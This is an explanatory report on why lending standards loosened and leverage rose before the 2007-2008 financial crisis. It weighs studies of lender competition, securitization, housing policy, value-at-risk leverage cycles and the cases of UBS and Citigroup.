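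Rising house prices could explain some of the response, even if no lender was watching its rivals. Di Maggio and Kermani's earlier study of the same rule found that the extra lending by national banks pushed up local house prices. Higher prices make buyers need loans with lower initial payments, and make lenders feel safer offering them. Di Maggio and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing areas with similar price changes between 2006 and 2008, and the results held up. The speed of the response also favours competition as the explanation, because house prices take time to rise.

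The exemption's start date is less clear-cut than the experiment requires. Hawke (2004), who headed the OCC, told a Senate committee that earlier regulations, legal opinions or court decisions had already exempted national banks from the kinds of law the rule listed. *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen 2004) recounts that the OCC had reached that conclusion about Georgia's law in 2003. If national banks were already partly free, a comparison of lending before and after January 2004 would understate the exemption's effect. The rule may have mattered mainly because it removed legal doubt. Rating agencies worried that investors could lose money on loans that broke state laws, and after the rule national banks became more likely to sell their mortgages.

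The sample also consists entirely of mortgages in private securitization deals. Lenders may have been more cautious with loans they kept.

### How a fast-growing lender takes its rivals' customers

Competition can also hurt a lender that doesn't change its lending rules. In *Competing for Deal Flow in Mortgage Markets*, Aiello, Garmaise and Natividad studied what happens to a bank when a nearby rival suddenly lends more. Simply comparing the two banks' lending would be misleading, because a growing neighbourhood brings business to both.

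They used the cut-offs that banks apply when judging applications. A bank might readily approve loans of just under three times the applicant's income but reject many that are just over. If, by chance, more applicants in one neighbourhood fall just below that line, the bank will lend more there than in a similar neighbourhood where more of them fall just above it, for reasons unrelated to the local economy.

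Aiello and colleagues had records of more than 200 million applications from 2003 to 2014. They randomly split the applications in half, using one half to find each bank's cut-offs and the other to measure the effects of the lucky and unlucky draws. They treated each census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, as a separate market for loans of a given size.

A bank that made 10 percent more loans in a neighbourhood one year received about 3.7 percent more applications there the next year. Aiello and colleagues suggest this happens because people see a busy lender as a good one. The effect was stronger for lenders that were already growing quickly, which could help a small newcomer become a major lender within a few years.

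Much of this growth came at the expense of other lenders. When the largest increase in lending by any local rival was 10 percent greater, a bank received about 1.9 percent fewer applications the following year. Extra lending by the three largest competitors, or by all competitors combined, had no measurable effect.

The bank that lost applicants also ended up with worse loans, which had higher loan-to-value ratios and interest rates and whose borrowers were more likely to fall at least 60 days behind on payments. The evidence on late payments is weaker than that on lost applications, and weaker still after adjusting for loan features. The main results held in the published version, Aiello, Garmaise and Natividad's *Competing for Deal Flow in Local Mortgage Markets* (2023).

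Garmaise told the UCLA Anderson Review that the other lenders received "fewer and lower-quality applications". The fast grower took many of the good customers and left its rivals to choose from the rest, which is displacement rather than copying. In the Price equation, such a rival would appear to have changed its conduct because its loans became riskier on average, even if it applied the same rules as before. Some lenders may also have relaxed their rules to replace lost business. Aiello and colleagues had interest rates and loan-to-value ratios for some loans, but they did not test whether other lenders imitated the fast grower's terms.

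The data include the crash and several years of recovery, so the finding is less specific to the boom. It is still the best evidence that growth spread risk both by giving the fastest lender a larger market share and by leaving its competitors with weaker borrowers.

### New lenders in a city, and the effect on existing ones

Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, concluded that existing lenders lowered their standards when large new lenders entered a local market. A longer version of the study, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), examined more than 50 million mortgage applications in 379 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. It measured lending standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders refused.

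The study compared each area with itself over time and removed the effects of nationwide changes in each year. The table shows how subprime refusals changed with a typical increase (one standard deviation) in each local condition. Subprime lenders refused about half of all applications on average. The last two rows are calculations from the study's estimates.

| Local condition that increased | Change in the subprime refusal rate |
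|---|---|
| Number of mortgage applications | −4 percentage points |
| Number of competing lenders | −3 points |
| House-price growth | −2 points |
| Share of loans sold within a year | −1 point up to 2003, −2 points from 2004 |
| New entrants' share of subprime applications | −2 points, at existing lenders only |

The estimated effect of the number of competing lenders is fragile. Applications and lenders tend to increase together, and people may apply more often where they expect to succeed. To deal with this, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues predicted subprime applications from the number and income of people moving into the area. With that adjustment, the effect of competing lenders changed sign and was no longer statistically significant.

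The result for new entrants is more persuasive because it covers only lenders that were already in the market. When entrants' share of subprime applications rose by 10 percentage points, existing subprime lenders' refusal rate fell by about 1.5 points. Among prime lenders, who dealt with safer borrowers, the same change was associated with a fall of only about 0.2 points. New entrants also paid slightly less for their funding, 2.7 percent of their liabilities a year compared with 2.9 percent for existing lenders, which would have helped them compete with local firms.

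But entrants might have chosen cities where they expected a boom, and existing lenders might have loosened their terms because they expected it too. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found almost no correlation between entry and the existing lenders' previous refusal rates. That makes it unlikely that strict local lenders attracted the entrants, but it doesn't rule out that both groups expected a boom. The study also had no data on credit scores, so a falling refusal rate could reflect better applicants rather than looser standards.

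The effect was modest. Entrants received 8 percent of subprime applications in an average area and year, a share that would have lowered existing lenders' refusal rate by little more than one percentage point.

The study's emphasis had changed by the time a journal published it. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) linked the crisis to growing demand for credit. Where demand grew faster, lenders refused a smaller share of applications and paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. The 2008 abstract had presented the entry of new competitors as one of the main findings, but the 2012 abstract does not mention it. The later abstract does not contradict the earlier result, and it allows that supply-side causes also played a part. Still, anyone who cites this research as proof that new competitors drove down standards is relying mostly on the drafts.

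### Competitive counties and concentrated states

Feng tested the charter-value theory more directly. If competition makes banks more willing to gamble, the effect on American mortgage lending should be largest where house prices swing widely. A bank that makes larger loans in those places earns more if prices keep rising and loses more if they fall.

Feng measured competition by the combined market share of the ten largest lenders in each county in 2000. Feng used geography to predict how much house prices would swing, because where water or steep land limits building, extra demand pushes up prices instead of producing more houses. Between 2000 and 2005, banks facing volatile house prices lowered their standards about twice as much in competitive counties as in concentrated ones. The measures of lending standards included loan size relative to income and the share of applications banks accepted.

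The effect appeared only at local banks. National banks did not respond to competition in any one county. This fits the theory, since a county's competitors have little effect on the future profits of a bank that operates in many states. After the crash, foreclosures and bank failures were more common in the volatile counties with the most competition.

Counties with many lenders may differ from counties with few in ways that Feng could not measure. The findings also concern each market's structure in 2000, so they do not show whether banks followed any particular competitor. Feng adds that competition has benefits, including lower interest margins for customers, and does not extend the conclusion beyond American mortgages in those years.

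Akins, Li, Ng and Rusticus found nearly the reverse in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016). In their comparison of American states, banks facing less competition took more risk and were more likely to fail or need intervention from regulators. Lenders in states with less competition also approved more mortgages before the crisis, and house prices there rose more and then fell more steeply. This is what Boyd and De Nicolò's theory predicts, although a comparison of states cannot show that high interest rates made borrowers riskier.

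The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. A state is a large area, and a family looking for a mortgage deals with lenders nearby. A state with few banks can also have many mortgage companies competing for the same borrowers. Feng's main measure counted all kinds of lender, but a measure that counted only commercial banks gave similar results, so competition from mortgage companies cannot be the whole explanation.

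Concentration is an imperfect measure of rivalry. Ireland had only a handful of major lenders, yet they intensely feared losing customers and becoming takeover targets. Akins and colleagues' findings give good reason to doubt that reducing the number of competitors would make banking safer, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that a lender loosens its terms after a nearby rival does.

### Shared optimism about house prices

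Lenders may have loosened their terms because nearly all of them expected house prices to keep rising. A lender confident of that could reasonably see a deposit as unnecessary, since rising prices would soon provide the same protection.

None of these studies measured what lenders believed. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that refusals fell where local prices rose faster, and that the effect was twice as large for subprime as for prime lenders. But they removed anything that changed across the whole country at once, so their estimates could not show whether a national mood of optimism had loosened every lender's standards by the same amount.

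Comparing one place with another can show that competition lowered standards, but not how much they would have fallen nationwide without it. This is the main limit of the statistical evidence. Optimism could easily account for more of the national decline than competition. Many of the Irish bankers lost their own money, which suggests that they believed in the boom.

Optimism explains the differences between lenders less well. Lenders outside the 2004 rule should not have become much more optimistic just because a regulator had exempted their rivals from state laws. Some executives had doubts and went ahead anyway. The head of Washington Mutual, for example, was worried about the housing market soon after his board considered a riskier strategy. Competition therefore still has a role in explaining why particular lenders lowered their standards when and where they did, and why some ignored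 their own warnings.

Competition and optimism also reinforced each other, because the extra lending that came from competition pushed up house prices. A study that attributes all the effects of rising prices to optimism will therefore understate the effect of competition.

Low interest rates are a related explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising its rate in mid-2004. After adjusting for local conditions, prime lenders refused many more applications in 2005 than in 2004, but subprime lenders did not. Low rates may have helped start the boom, but they do not explain why subprime standards stayed loose for so long after rates went up.

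### Securitization

A lender that plans to sell a mortgage has less reason to worry about whether the borrower will repay. In Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' study, subprime refusal rates were lower where lenders sold more of their loans, and the relationship became stronger after 2003. Allowing for loan sales shrank the estimated effect of the number of competing lenders by only about a sixth, which suggests that securitization accounts for little of competition's apparent effect.

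Feng also found similar results after excluding securitized loans. The Irish banks kept most of their property loans on their books and still lowered their standards. Competition could therefore lower standards without securitization.

Competition probably made the effect of securitization funding on lending larger. *Funding Shocks and Competition in the Mortgage Market* (Korgaonkar, 2019) found that when private securitization provided more money, lending grew faster in more competitive places, and non-bank lenders responded most. A mortgage company that relies on selling its loans can expand quickly when investors have money to spend, and its local competitors then have to decide whether to keep up.

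The firms that bought and pooled the loans were also competing. Simkovic (2013), in *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization*, argues that competition among them mattered most. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the main buyers, they could monitor lenders and refuse to buy bad loans. As Wall Street firms bought more mortgages, a lender that one buyer turned away could sell to another. Lenders were also merging, which gave them more bargaining power. Simkovic finds that these changes coincided with the fall in standards from 2004 to 2007, and that Fannie and Freddie stayed more careful than the private buyers.

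Simkovic also points out that competitive mortgage securitization had collapsed twice before, after booms in the 1880s and the 1920s. Both times, investors relied on the reputation of the company selling the securities instead of examining the individual loans, whose quality got worse over time. Three collapses are too few to separate the effect of competition from that of the credit booms that came with it. The argument is more convincing for the most recent collapse because Fannie Mae executives described the competitive pressure in 2005.

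If Simkovic is right, some of the apparent effect of securitization came from competition among the firms that securitized mortgages. Investors' demand for mortgage bonds explains where the money came from, and competition helps explain why those firms did not use their position as loan buyers to insist on better loans.

### Government housing policy

Some critics blame the government for pushing lenders to make loans to people who could not afford them. They usually point to the targets that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to meet and to the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in poorer parts of the areas where they take deposits.

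Some evidence supports this view. A 2012 study by Agarwal and co-authors, cited in Di Maggio and colleagues' draft, found that banks lent 5 percent more in the six quarters around an examination under the act, and that these loans defaulted more often. Banks evidently took some extra risk to satisfy their examiners.

However, the act did not cover independent mortgage companies, which made about half of the higher-priced loans. Simkovic finds no evidence that the act caused the crisis and concludes that the targets for Fannie and Freddie played at most a limited role. One reason is the growth of synthetic collateralized debt obligations, contracts that let investors bet on existing mortgage bonds. These bets financed no new mortgages, so housing targets gave nobody a reason to make them. Mortgage lenders also lobbied against rules that would have required safer loans, which they would be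 unlikely to do if the government were forcing them to take risks.

Most of the loosening therefore had causes other than housing policy. Housing policy probably added to the risks at Fannie Mae and at banks preparing for an examination, but it cannot explain the conduct of the specialist lenders that loosened standards the most, or Irish loans to property developers.

The OCC's decision to exempt national banks from state laws is more likely to have lowered standards, and it did so partly through competition. Some of the extra risk came from lenders that the exemption did not cover. Any attempt to divide the blame between government policy and competition would have to decide which of them was responsible for those lenders' loans.

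## How higher leverage spread among banks and securities firms

High leverage and loose lending standards spread for somewhat different reasons. A lender that loosens its terms can quickly take customers from its rivals. Borrowing more does not directly win a firm customers, but it may raise the firm's reported return on equity and fund its expansion.

### Leverage at the largest firms

The GAO calculated the leverage of four large American securities firms from their annual reports. Its figures leave out Bear Stearns, the fifth large securities firm. The last row is a simple average of the four firms.

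| | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Average | 29.1 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 30.6 |

Leverage rose at all four firms between 2003 and 2007, by almost 50% on average. But about half of the increase came in 2007, when mortgage losses were reducing the firms' capital. If a firm with $100 of assets and $4 of capital loses $1, its leverage rises from 25 to 33 even though it hasn't borrowed any more.

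The figures up to 2006 therefore better reflect the leverage the firms chose. By 2006, Morgan Stanley had its highest leverage since at least 1998, but the other three firms were below their 1998 levels, and Merrill Lynch was no more leveraged than in 2004. In *Liquidity and Leverage*, Adrian and Shin (2008) followed all five firms from 2001 and described their leverage as fairly constant before 2007, except at Goldman Sachs. Morgan Stanley was also an exception, according to the GAO's figures.

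Some published ratios are higher than those in the table. According to Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the five firms' leverage in 2007 at up to 40 by one measure. The choice of measure matters less to a firm's survival than it might seem, because even at 33.4, the table's highest ratio for 2007, a 3 percent fall in asset values would wipe out a firm.

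Adrian and Shin found that American commercial banks as a group, by contrast, tended to keep their leverage steady as they grew. But Citigroup's leverage rose from 18 in 2000 to 32 at the end of 2007, according to the commission, partly because in late 2007 it took back assets that it had kept off its balance sheet.

European regulators mainly compared a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, so a bank could add many assets with low risk weights before the official ratio moved much. In early 2009 the Swiss bank UBS had core capital of at least 10.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets but only about 2.5 percent of its unweighted assets, according to UBS's *First quarter 2009 report* (2009). It looked well capitalised by the official measure, yet it had assets of about 40 times its core capital. UBS had by then taken huge losses and begun to shrink, so these figures illustrate the gap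 between the two measures better than they illustrate the earlier build-up of leverage. UBS's senior managers were discussing the rapid growth of the balance sheet as early as 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), but they set no hard limits on it until mid-2007.

### How rising prices led firms to borrow more

When house prices rise, a family's leverage falls. A family with a $100,000 house and a $90,000 mortgage has leverage of 10. If the house gains 10 percent, the family has $20,000 of its own in a $110,000 house, and its leverage is 5.5. Adrian and Shin found this pattern among American households as a group between 1963 and 2006. They found the opposite among securities firms, whose leverage rose when their assets grew.

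In Adrian and Shin's example, a firm wants to keep its leverage at 10. It owns $100 of securities, has borrowed $90, and has $10 of capital. If the securities gain 1 percent, the firm's capital rises to $11 and its leverage falls to 101/11, or 9.18. To get back to 10, the firm responds to this $1 gain by borrowing $9 and buying more securities, which brings its assets to $110.

A firm with a target leverage of L responds to a gain of g by buying (L − 1) × g of assets. At a leverage of 25, the firm buys $24 of assets for every $1 it gains.

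So far the firm has only restored its old leverage. Leverage rises above the old level when the target itself depends on measured risk. Many financial firms measure their risk by value-at-risk, a loss so large that they expect to exceed it only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. Suppose a firm holds capital equal to λ times its value-at-risk, and let V be the value-at-risk per dollar of assets. Then

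leverage = assets / capital = 1 / (λ × V)

Calm markets reduce V, so the firm can support more assets with the same capital. The table shows one round up and one round down for an invented firm, with λ equal to 1.

| | Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, V is 4% | $100.0 | $96.0 | $4.0 | 25.0 |
| Prices rise by 1% | $101.0 | $96.0 | $5.0 | 20.2 |
| V falls to 3.5%, and the firm borrows and buys $41.9 | $142.9 | $137.9 | $5.0 | 28.6 |
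| Prices fall by 1% | $141.4 | $137.9 | $3.6 | 39.6 |
| V returns to 4%, and the firm sells $52.1 | $89.3 | $85.7 | $3.6 | 25.0 |

The firm buys $24 of the $41.9 to restore its old leverage and the rest because measured risk fell. When prices fall again, it has to sell more than it bought, and it ends up smaller than it began even though prices are almost back where they started.

One firm's purchases hardly affect the market, but if many firms follow the same rule, their buying raises prices further. Higher prices give them all more capital, and a steadily rising market also looks less risky, so they buy again. The example exaggerates the speed of this process, since in Adrian and Shin's data a firm's assets seldom changed by more than a fifth in a quarter.

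A firm's managers can raise its leverage without ever feeling reckless. In a later paper, *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin modelled firms that keep their probability of default constant, so they borrow more when risk looks lower. The danger is that the risk measure is wrong for all of them at once. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, quotes Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, who said in 2007 that the firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Events that rare should practically never happen, so his remark is better evidence of flaws in the risk models than of extraordinary markets.

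There is good evidence for the first part of the cycle. Adrian and Shin found that the five securities firms' leverage rose with their assets and fell after their value-at-risk had been high. The firms adjusted their leverage mainly through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price, usually very soon, so the deal is in effect a short-term loan with the security as collateral.

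The link between leverage and assets is partly arithmetic, since a firm that grows without raising capital must become more leveraged. Firms could have sold new shares to pay for their growth, but Adrian and Shin (2011), in *Financial Intermediary Balance Sheet Management*, concluded that banks are reluctant to do so even in booms, when selling shares is easiest.

There is less evidence that the firms' purchases then moved prices. Adrian and Shin tested whether the weekly growth of dealers' repos predicted the next week's change in the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility based on option prices. Including repo growth in the forecast raised the share of the variation they could predict from 4.9 to 9 percent. Repo growth predicted the price investors paid for protection against volatility, but not volatility itself. That fits the idea that more borrowing makes investors more willing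 to take risk, but it does not show that the firms' borrowing pushed up the price of mortgage bonds.

### Return targets and the case of UBS

Return on equity rises with leverage, so a board that bases its return-on-equity target on its rivals' results gives its managers a reason to borrow, even if it never mentions leverage. Suppose two firms both earn 0.8 percent on their assets. The first, with Goldman's 2003 leverage of 18.7, would report a return on equity of 15 percent. The second, with Morgan Stanley's 24.2, would report 19.4 percent. To match the second firm without borrowing more, the first would have to earn 1.04 percent on its assets, which is hard in a competitive market.

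According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS's board set very ambitious targets for profits, costs and the investment bank's position against its direct competitors, and UBS announced publicly that it wanted to overtake them.

UBS's fixed-income business, which traded bonds and loans, was falling behind, according to the bank's 2008 report to shareholders, reproduced in part on the blog The Recapitulator (2008). In 2005 UBS worked with outside consultants to find out where it trailed its rivals. One consultant compared it, product by product, with a "composite leader" made up of the top three firms in each product. The consultant advised UBS to close its main gaps, including those in subprime and adjustable-rate mortgage products, but did not consider how much risk UBS could bear.

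The top three firms in one product may not be the top three in another, so perhaps no real bank was as strong in every product as the benchmark UBS used. As with Countrywide's matching policy, a bank that tried to match the leaders in every product could end up with more risk than any of its rivals.

UBS's board thought of itself as cautious. The bank repeatedly turned down risky buyout loans and requests for higher risk limits, and it strongly preferred securities that it could sell easily. Assets that looked safe were therefore the obvious place to grow. UBS was building collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool bonds and divide the payments into a new set of tranches. The bonds in these CDOs were mostly mortgage bonds. The safest tranche, called "super senior", ranked above the other AAA tranches. UBS kept it because it paid too little interest to attract outside investors.

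Such an asset can still produce a high return on equity if a firm holds almost no capital against it. Suppose it earns 0.15 percentage points a year more than it costs to fund. With $4 of capital for every $100 of the asset, the extra return on equity is under 4 percent. With $1 of capital, it is 15 percent. UBS also kept funding costs low by lending to all its business lines on the same favourable terms, which its high credit rating made possible. It did not charge more for riskier uses of the money.

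UBS held $50 billion of super-senior tranches when the crisis began and wrote them down by about $21.7 billion. Its write-downs from 2007 to mid-2008 totaled $42.8 billion, far more than most competitors'.

Some of UBS's rivals had begun to cut back their securitization business and their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's fixed-income managers also saw signs of trouble in housing, but in May 2007 they still expected considerable growth, and the bank kept more super-senior tranches in the first half of that year. A bank that wants to catch up with its rivals may be slow to follow them out of a market because it sees their retreat as an opportunity.

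The Swiss commission found that pressure to catch up with competitors had helped lead to several of UBS's mistakes, but it found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken reckless risks to earn bigger bonuses. UBS had not tried to estimate how much each cause contributed, so these reports don't show whether the bank would have bought far less if its funding had been more expensive and its rivals just as successful.

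### Citigroup and Prince's remark about dancing

In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, made the best-known remark about competitive pressure in the crisis. The Independent quotes him as saying that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Prince was talking about loans for buyouts, in which a private-equity fund buys a company largely with borrowed money, though people often repeat the remark as if it were about subprime mortgages.

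Prince defended the remark before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in April 2010. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent when risk is rewarded* (2010), he said Citigroup could have lost market share or important employees if it had stayed out. He also said he had asked regulators to restrain this lending across the industry. The Naked Capitalism post calls for evidence of that. Such a request would have made sense, because a limit on every bank would not have sent Citigroup's staff to its competitors.

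Prince had told the commission's investigators a few weeks earlier, in an interview published as *Charles Prince* (2010), that Citigroup's consumer business had stayed out of what he called exotic mortgages for several years and had lost revenue as a result. When colleagues wanted to buy the subprime lender Ameriquest, he agreed only on condition that it stop making such loans. So Citigroup could hold back from these mortgages while it felt unable to hold back from buyout loans, perhaps because the bankers who arrange buyout loans can easily move to a rival.

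But Prince also said he had not known that Citigroup was lending to mortgage companies through warehouse lines, which the investigators found totaled more than $11 billion. He said he did not learn until September 2007 that the bank held super-senior tranches of CDOs. Citigroup had left these out of the subprime exposure totals it presented to the SEC in June, because rating agencies considered a default extremely unlikely. Prince had an obvious interest in claiming ignorance after the losses. If he was telling the truth, his remark about dancing explains Citigroup's buyout loans but not its CDO positions, which grew without any decision by him to keep up with rivals.

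### How off-balance-sheet vehicles hid leverage

Some of Citigroup's CDO exposure came from a promise called a liquidity put. A separate legal entity, or vehicle, funded the securities it owned by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. Citigroup promised to provide the money if the vehicle could not find buyers for its paper. Prince pointed out that banks had long sold similar guarantees to ordinary companies and rarely had to pay. Such a guarantee earns a fee and requires no money at first, so the securities need not appear among the bank's own assets.

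Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $5 of capital and a profit of $0.80. Its leverage is 20 and its return on equity is 16 percent. It then guarantees the funding of a vehicle with $40 of assets, for a fee of 0.2 percent, or $0.08. Return on equity rises to 17.6 percent and reported leverage stays at 20, so the bank appears to earn more from the same assets, although it now stands behind $140 of assets, 28 times its capital. If investors stop buying the vehicle's debt, the bank has to fund the other $40 just when borrowing is hard.

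Splitting a firm's return on equity into return on assets and leverage can mislead an outsider when some of the leverage is hidden in off-balance-sheet vehicles. The hidden leverage raises the reported return on assets, which looks like good management, and a rival that tries to match that return may set up its own vehicles.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated that including the assets Citigroup still kept off its balance sheet would have raised its leverage at the end of 2007 from 32 to 48. In testimony, the investor Bass (2010) gave a figure of 68.4 for the same date. Bass also counted off-balance-sheet exposures but divided by tangible common equity, a narrower definition of capital, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

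### Did the SEC's 2004 rule raise leverage?

Goldman Sachs already had a leverage of 34.5 in 1998, as the table of leverage ratios shows. This casts doubt on a popular account that blames the SEC for the securities firms' leverage. In that account, the SEC removed a limit of 12 to 1 in 2004, and the firms' leverage then rose to 30 or more.

The 12-to-1 limit applied to a trading subsidiary's debt relative to its "net capital", a measure that deducts a safety margin, or haircut, for each risky asset. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012) explains that the SEC kept the limit but let the largest firms use their own risk models to set the haircuts. The GAO found that neither these firms nor their subsidiaries faced a simple cap on total leverage before or after the change.

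The new method could still have allowed more borrowing. The SEC expected it to reduce the deductions by about 40 percent on average. Suppose a subsidiary has $10 of capital before deductions of $5, which leaves net capital of $5. If the deductions fall by 40 percent to $3, net capital rises to $7, and the firm could move the extra $2 to another part of its business and borrow against it there. Kwak argues on these grounds that the rule may well have contributed to higher leverage, but adds that nobody can tell by how much and that the effect may have been small.

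SEC staff told the GAO that the subsidiaries had generally not used the lower haircuts to take larger positions, and that most of the borrowing came from customers' business, such as loans to investors and repos. Officials at one of the firms said market conditions and business opportunities had probably driven its increase in leverage. Both the SEC and the firm had reason to play down the rule's effect.

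The timing of the increases provides more independent evidence. Three of the four firms in the GAO's table had already raised their leverage noticeably by the end of 2004, when the new method had been in use for at most a few months. Merrill Lynch's leverage then stayed at or below its 2004 level until 2007. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012) also notes that leverage was as high in 1997 and 1998 as just before the crisis. Kwak fairly replies that 1998 was itself a year of financial crisis, so a return to that year's leverage was no sign of safety. But the earlier peak shows that firms could reach such levels under the old rule.

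The American Banker opinion article *SEC exemption that fanned crisis remains on the books* blames the new method because Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns failed under it. Their failure is good evidence that the method did not protect them, but not that it made them borrow more. The 2004 change also introduced capital requirements based on value-at-risk, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. These requirements loosen when markets are calm, so they could do little to restrain the leverage cycle. The rule probably added a little to leverage, but it was not the main cause of the increase.

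### Copying rivals or reacting to the same prices

Leverage could have risen at several firms because they copied each other, or because they all responded to the same prices, risk models and rules. If the less leveraged firms were copying the most leveraged one, the gap between them should have narrowed. In the GAO's figures it widened, from 7 points in 2003 to about 10 in 2006. Morgan Stanley, which already had the highest leverage of the four, increased it the most. The gap narrowed in 2007, but mainly because Merrill Lynch's leverage jumped in a year of heavy losses. Four firms are too few to settle the question, and they might have been trying to match each other's profits or growth rather than leverage.

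The longer record also fits the view that firms were reacting to the same conditions. Securities firms' leverage rose and fell with their assets for decades before the mortgage boom. After a build-up before 1998, most of the big firms cut both sharply in the last quarter of that year. However, Adrian and Shin did not test for imitation, and firms could have imitated each other in setting their capital targets. A firm that wants the same credit rating as its competitors will try to hold about as much capital as they do for each dollar of measured risk.

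There is better evidence that firms copied each other in choosing which businesses to enter. UBS compared itself with the leaders in each product and expanded where it was behind, and Prince felt he had to stay in buyout lending because others were in it. The Swiss commission observed that, at least towards the end of the boom, the CDO business could continue only as long as firms like UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept the super-senior tranches themselves. A firm competing for the fees therefore needed a bigger balance sheet, and it would usually borrow to get one.

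Firms probably copied each other's businesses more than their leverage, and most of the rise in leverage before 2007 came from firms responding to the same rising prices and low measured risk. But they still affected each other's leverage through bond prices. When one firm borrowed to buy mortgage bonds, it supported the price of the bonds its rivals already owned. The rivals' capital rose and their measured risk fell, which gave them room to borrow more even if they ignored what the first firm was doing.

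## Why risk managers, rating agencies and regulators did not stop the loosening

Risk managers could have refused the loans and investments that later ruined their banks, rating agencies could have withheld top grades from the bonds, and regulators could have ordered the banks to stop. People in all three positions sometimes saw the danger, but their jobs, fees or budgets often depended on the firms or colleagues they were checking. Many also shared the general confidence in property prices.

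### How banks lost their cautious managers

Nyberg's commission saw no sign that the Irish banks had replaced their strict managers as part of a policy to encourage risk-taking, though the replacements may have had that effect.

A bank that judges its lending managers only on growth can lose its cautious ones without anyone intending it. Suppose it has 100 managers, half of them cautious, and each year it replaces the ten whose lending has grown least. Cautious managers turn down more applications, so all ten are cautious. If half of the newcomers are cautious too, the number of cautious managers falls by five a year, from 50 to 25 after five years.

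Some of those who stayed kept quiet. A minority of the people Nyberg's commission interviewed thought they might have lost their jobs or reputations if they had kept opposing their bank's strategy. The commission found it hard to judge how real this threat was, and people who said nothing at the time have a reason to exaggerate it.

Some Irish banks also had weak risk departments. In 2007, when Anglo's property loans had grown very large, its finance director took on the duties of chief risk officer as well. Irish Nationwide had no chief risk officer for most of the period, and at times its credit committee consisted mainly of the lenders whose loans it was supposed to question. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland had well-staffed risk departments that were represented at the top executive level, but these departments did not stop the frequent exceptions to policy.

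Several American firms removed people who had urged caution. In 2006, Merrill Lynch dismissed Jeffrey Kronthal, who had limited its CDO holdings, and those holdings then grew quickly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report describes how Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a job dealing with government after she warned against taking too much risk. Freddie Mac lost its chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, in 2005, after he objected to looser lending standards.

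These cases are suggestive, but investigators looked for ignored warnings at firms that had failed. Firms that survived may also have dismissed cautious managers, and managers lose their jobs for many reasons. A comparison across many banks is more informative. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American bank holding companies on how independent and powerful their risk managers were, based on measures such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay. Banks with higher scores had less tail risk and fewer bad loans, and they did better in the crisis.

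A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, so the officer may not be the reason the bank avoided them. A strong risk department can also miss a danger outside its usual work, such as Irish Life and Permanent's reliance on wholesale funding.

### What happened when a bank paid for volume

A bank's risk managers rely on loan officers to report honestly on borrowers. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied what happened to those reports when a large American bank began paying officers based on how much they lent.

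The bank was one of the five largest in the country. For years its small-business loan officers in New England had earned a fixed salary for judging applications. Other lenders in the area had introduced performance pay, and in 2004 the division's managers decided to try it too. From January 2005, about half of the officers received 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions. The bank also told these officers to find new business.

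After a merger, the bank still had two personnel computer systems, and it introduced the bonus for everyone on one of them. The two groups of officers were therefore not randomly assigned, but in 2004 they had received similar applications and made similar loans. Agarwal and Ben-David compared how each group's lending changed in 2005, using more than 30,000 applications handled by over 130 officers.

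The officers on the new scheme made 31 percent more loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger, so they lent about 50 percent more in total. They did this by approving more of the applications they already had, not by attracting more or better ones. In 17 percent of cases they approved more money than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent among officers on a fixed salary. The default rate rose by 24 percent, which, combined with the larger number of loans, implies about 60 percent more defaults.

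The additional risk was hard to see on paper. Borrowers' credit scores were no worse than before, and officers charged the same interest rates. But officers paid by volume gave more weight to credit scores and less to their own assessment of the applicant, which might include doubts raised in an interview. The bonus scheme excluded officers if reviewers found more than 5 percent of their approvals unsatisfactory, but reviewers checking the paperwork would have had trouble detecting doubts that an officer had chosen to ignore.

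Credit scores also stopped predicting which of these officers' loans would default. The bank's past experience was still a good guide to normal-sized loans, but the officers were now making larger ones. A risk manager who relied on a statistical model would therefore have had worse information just as the officers' judgment became less reliable.

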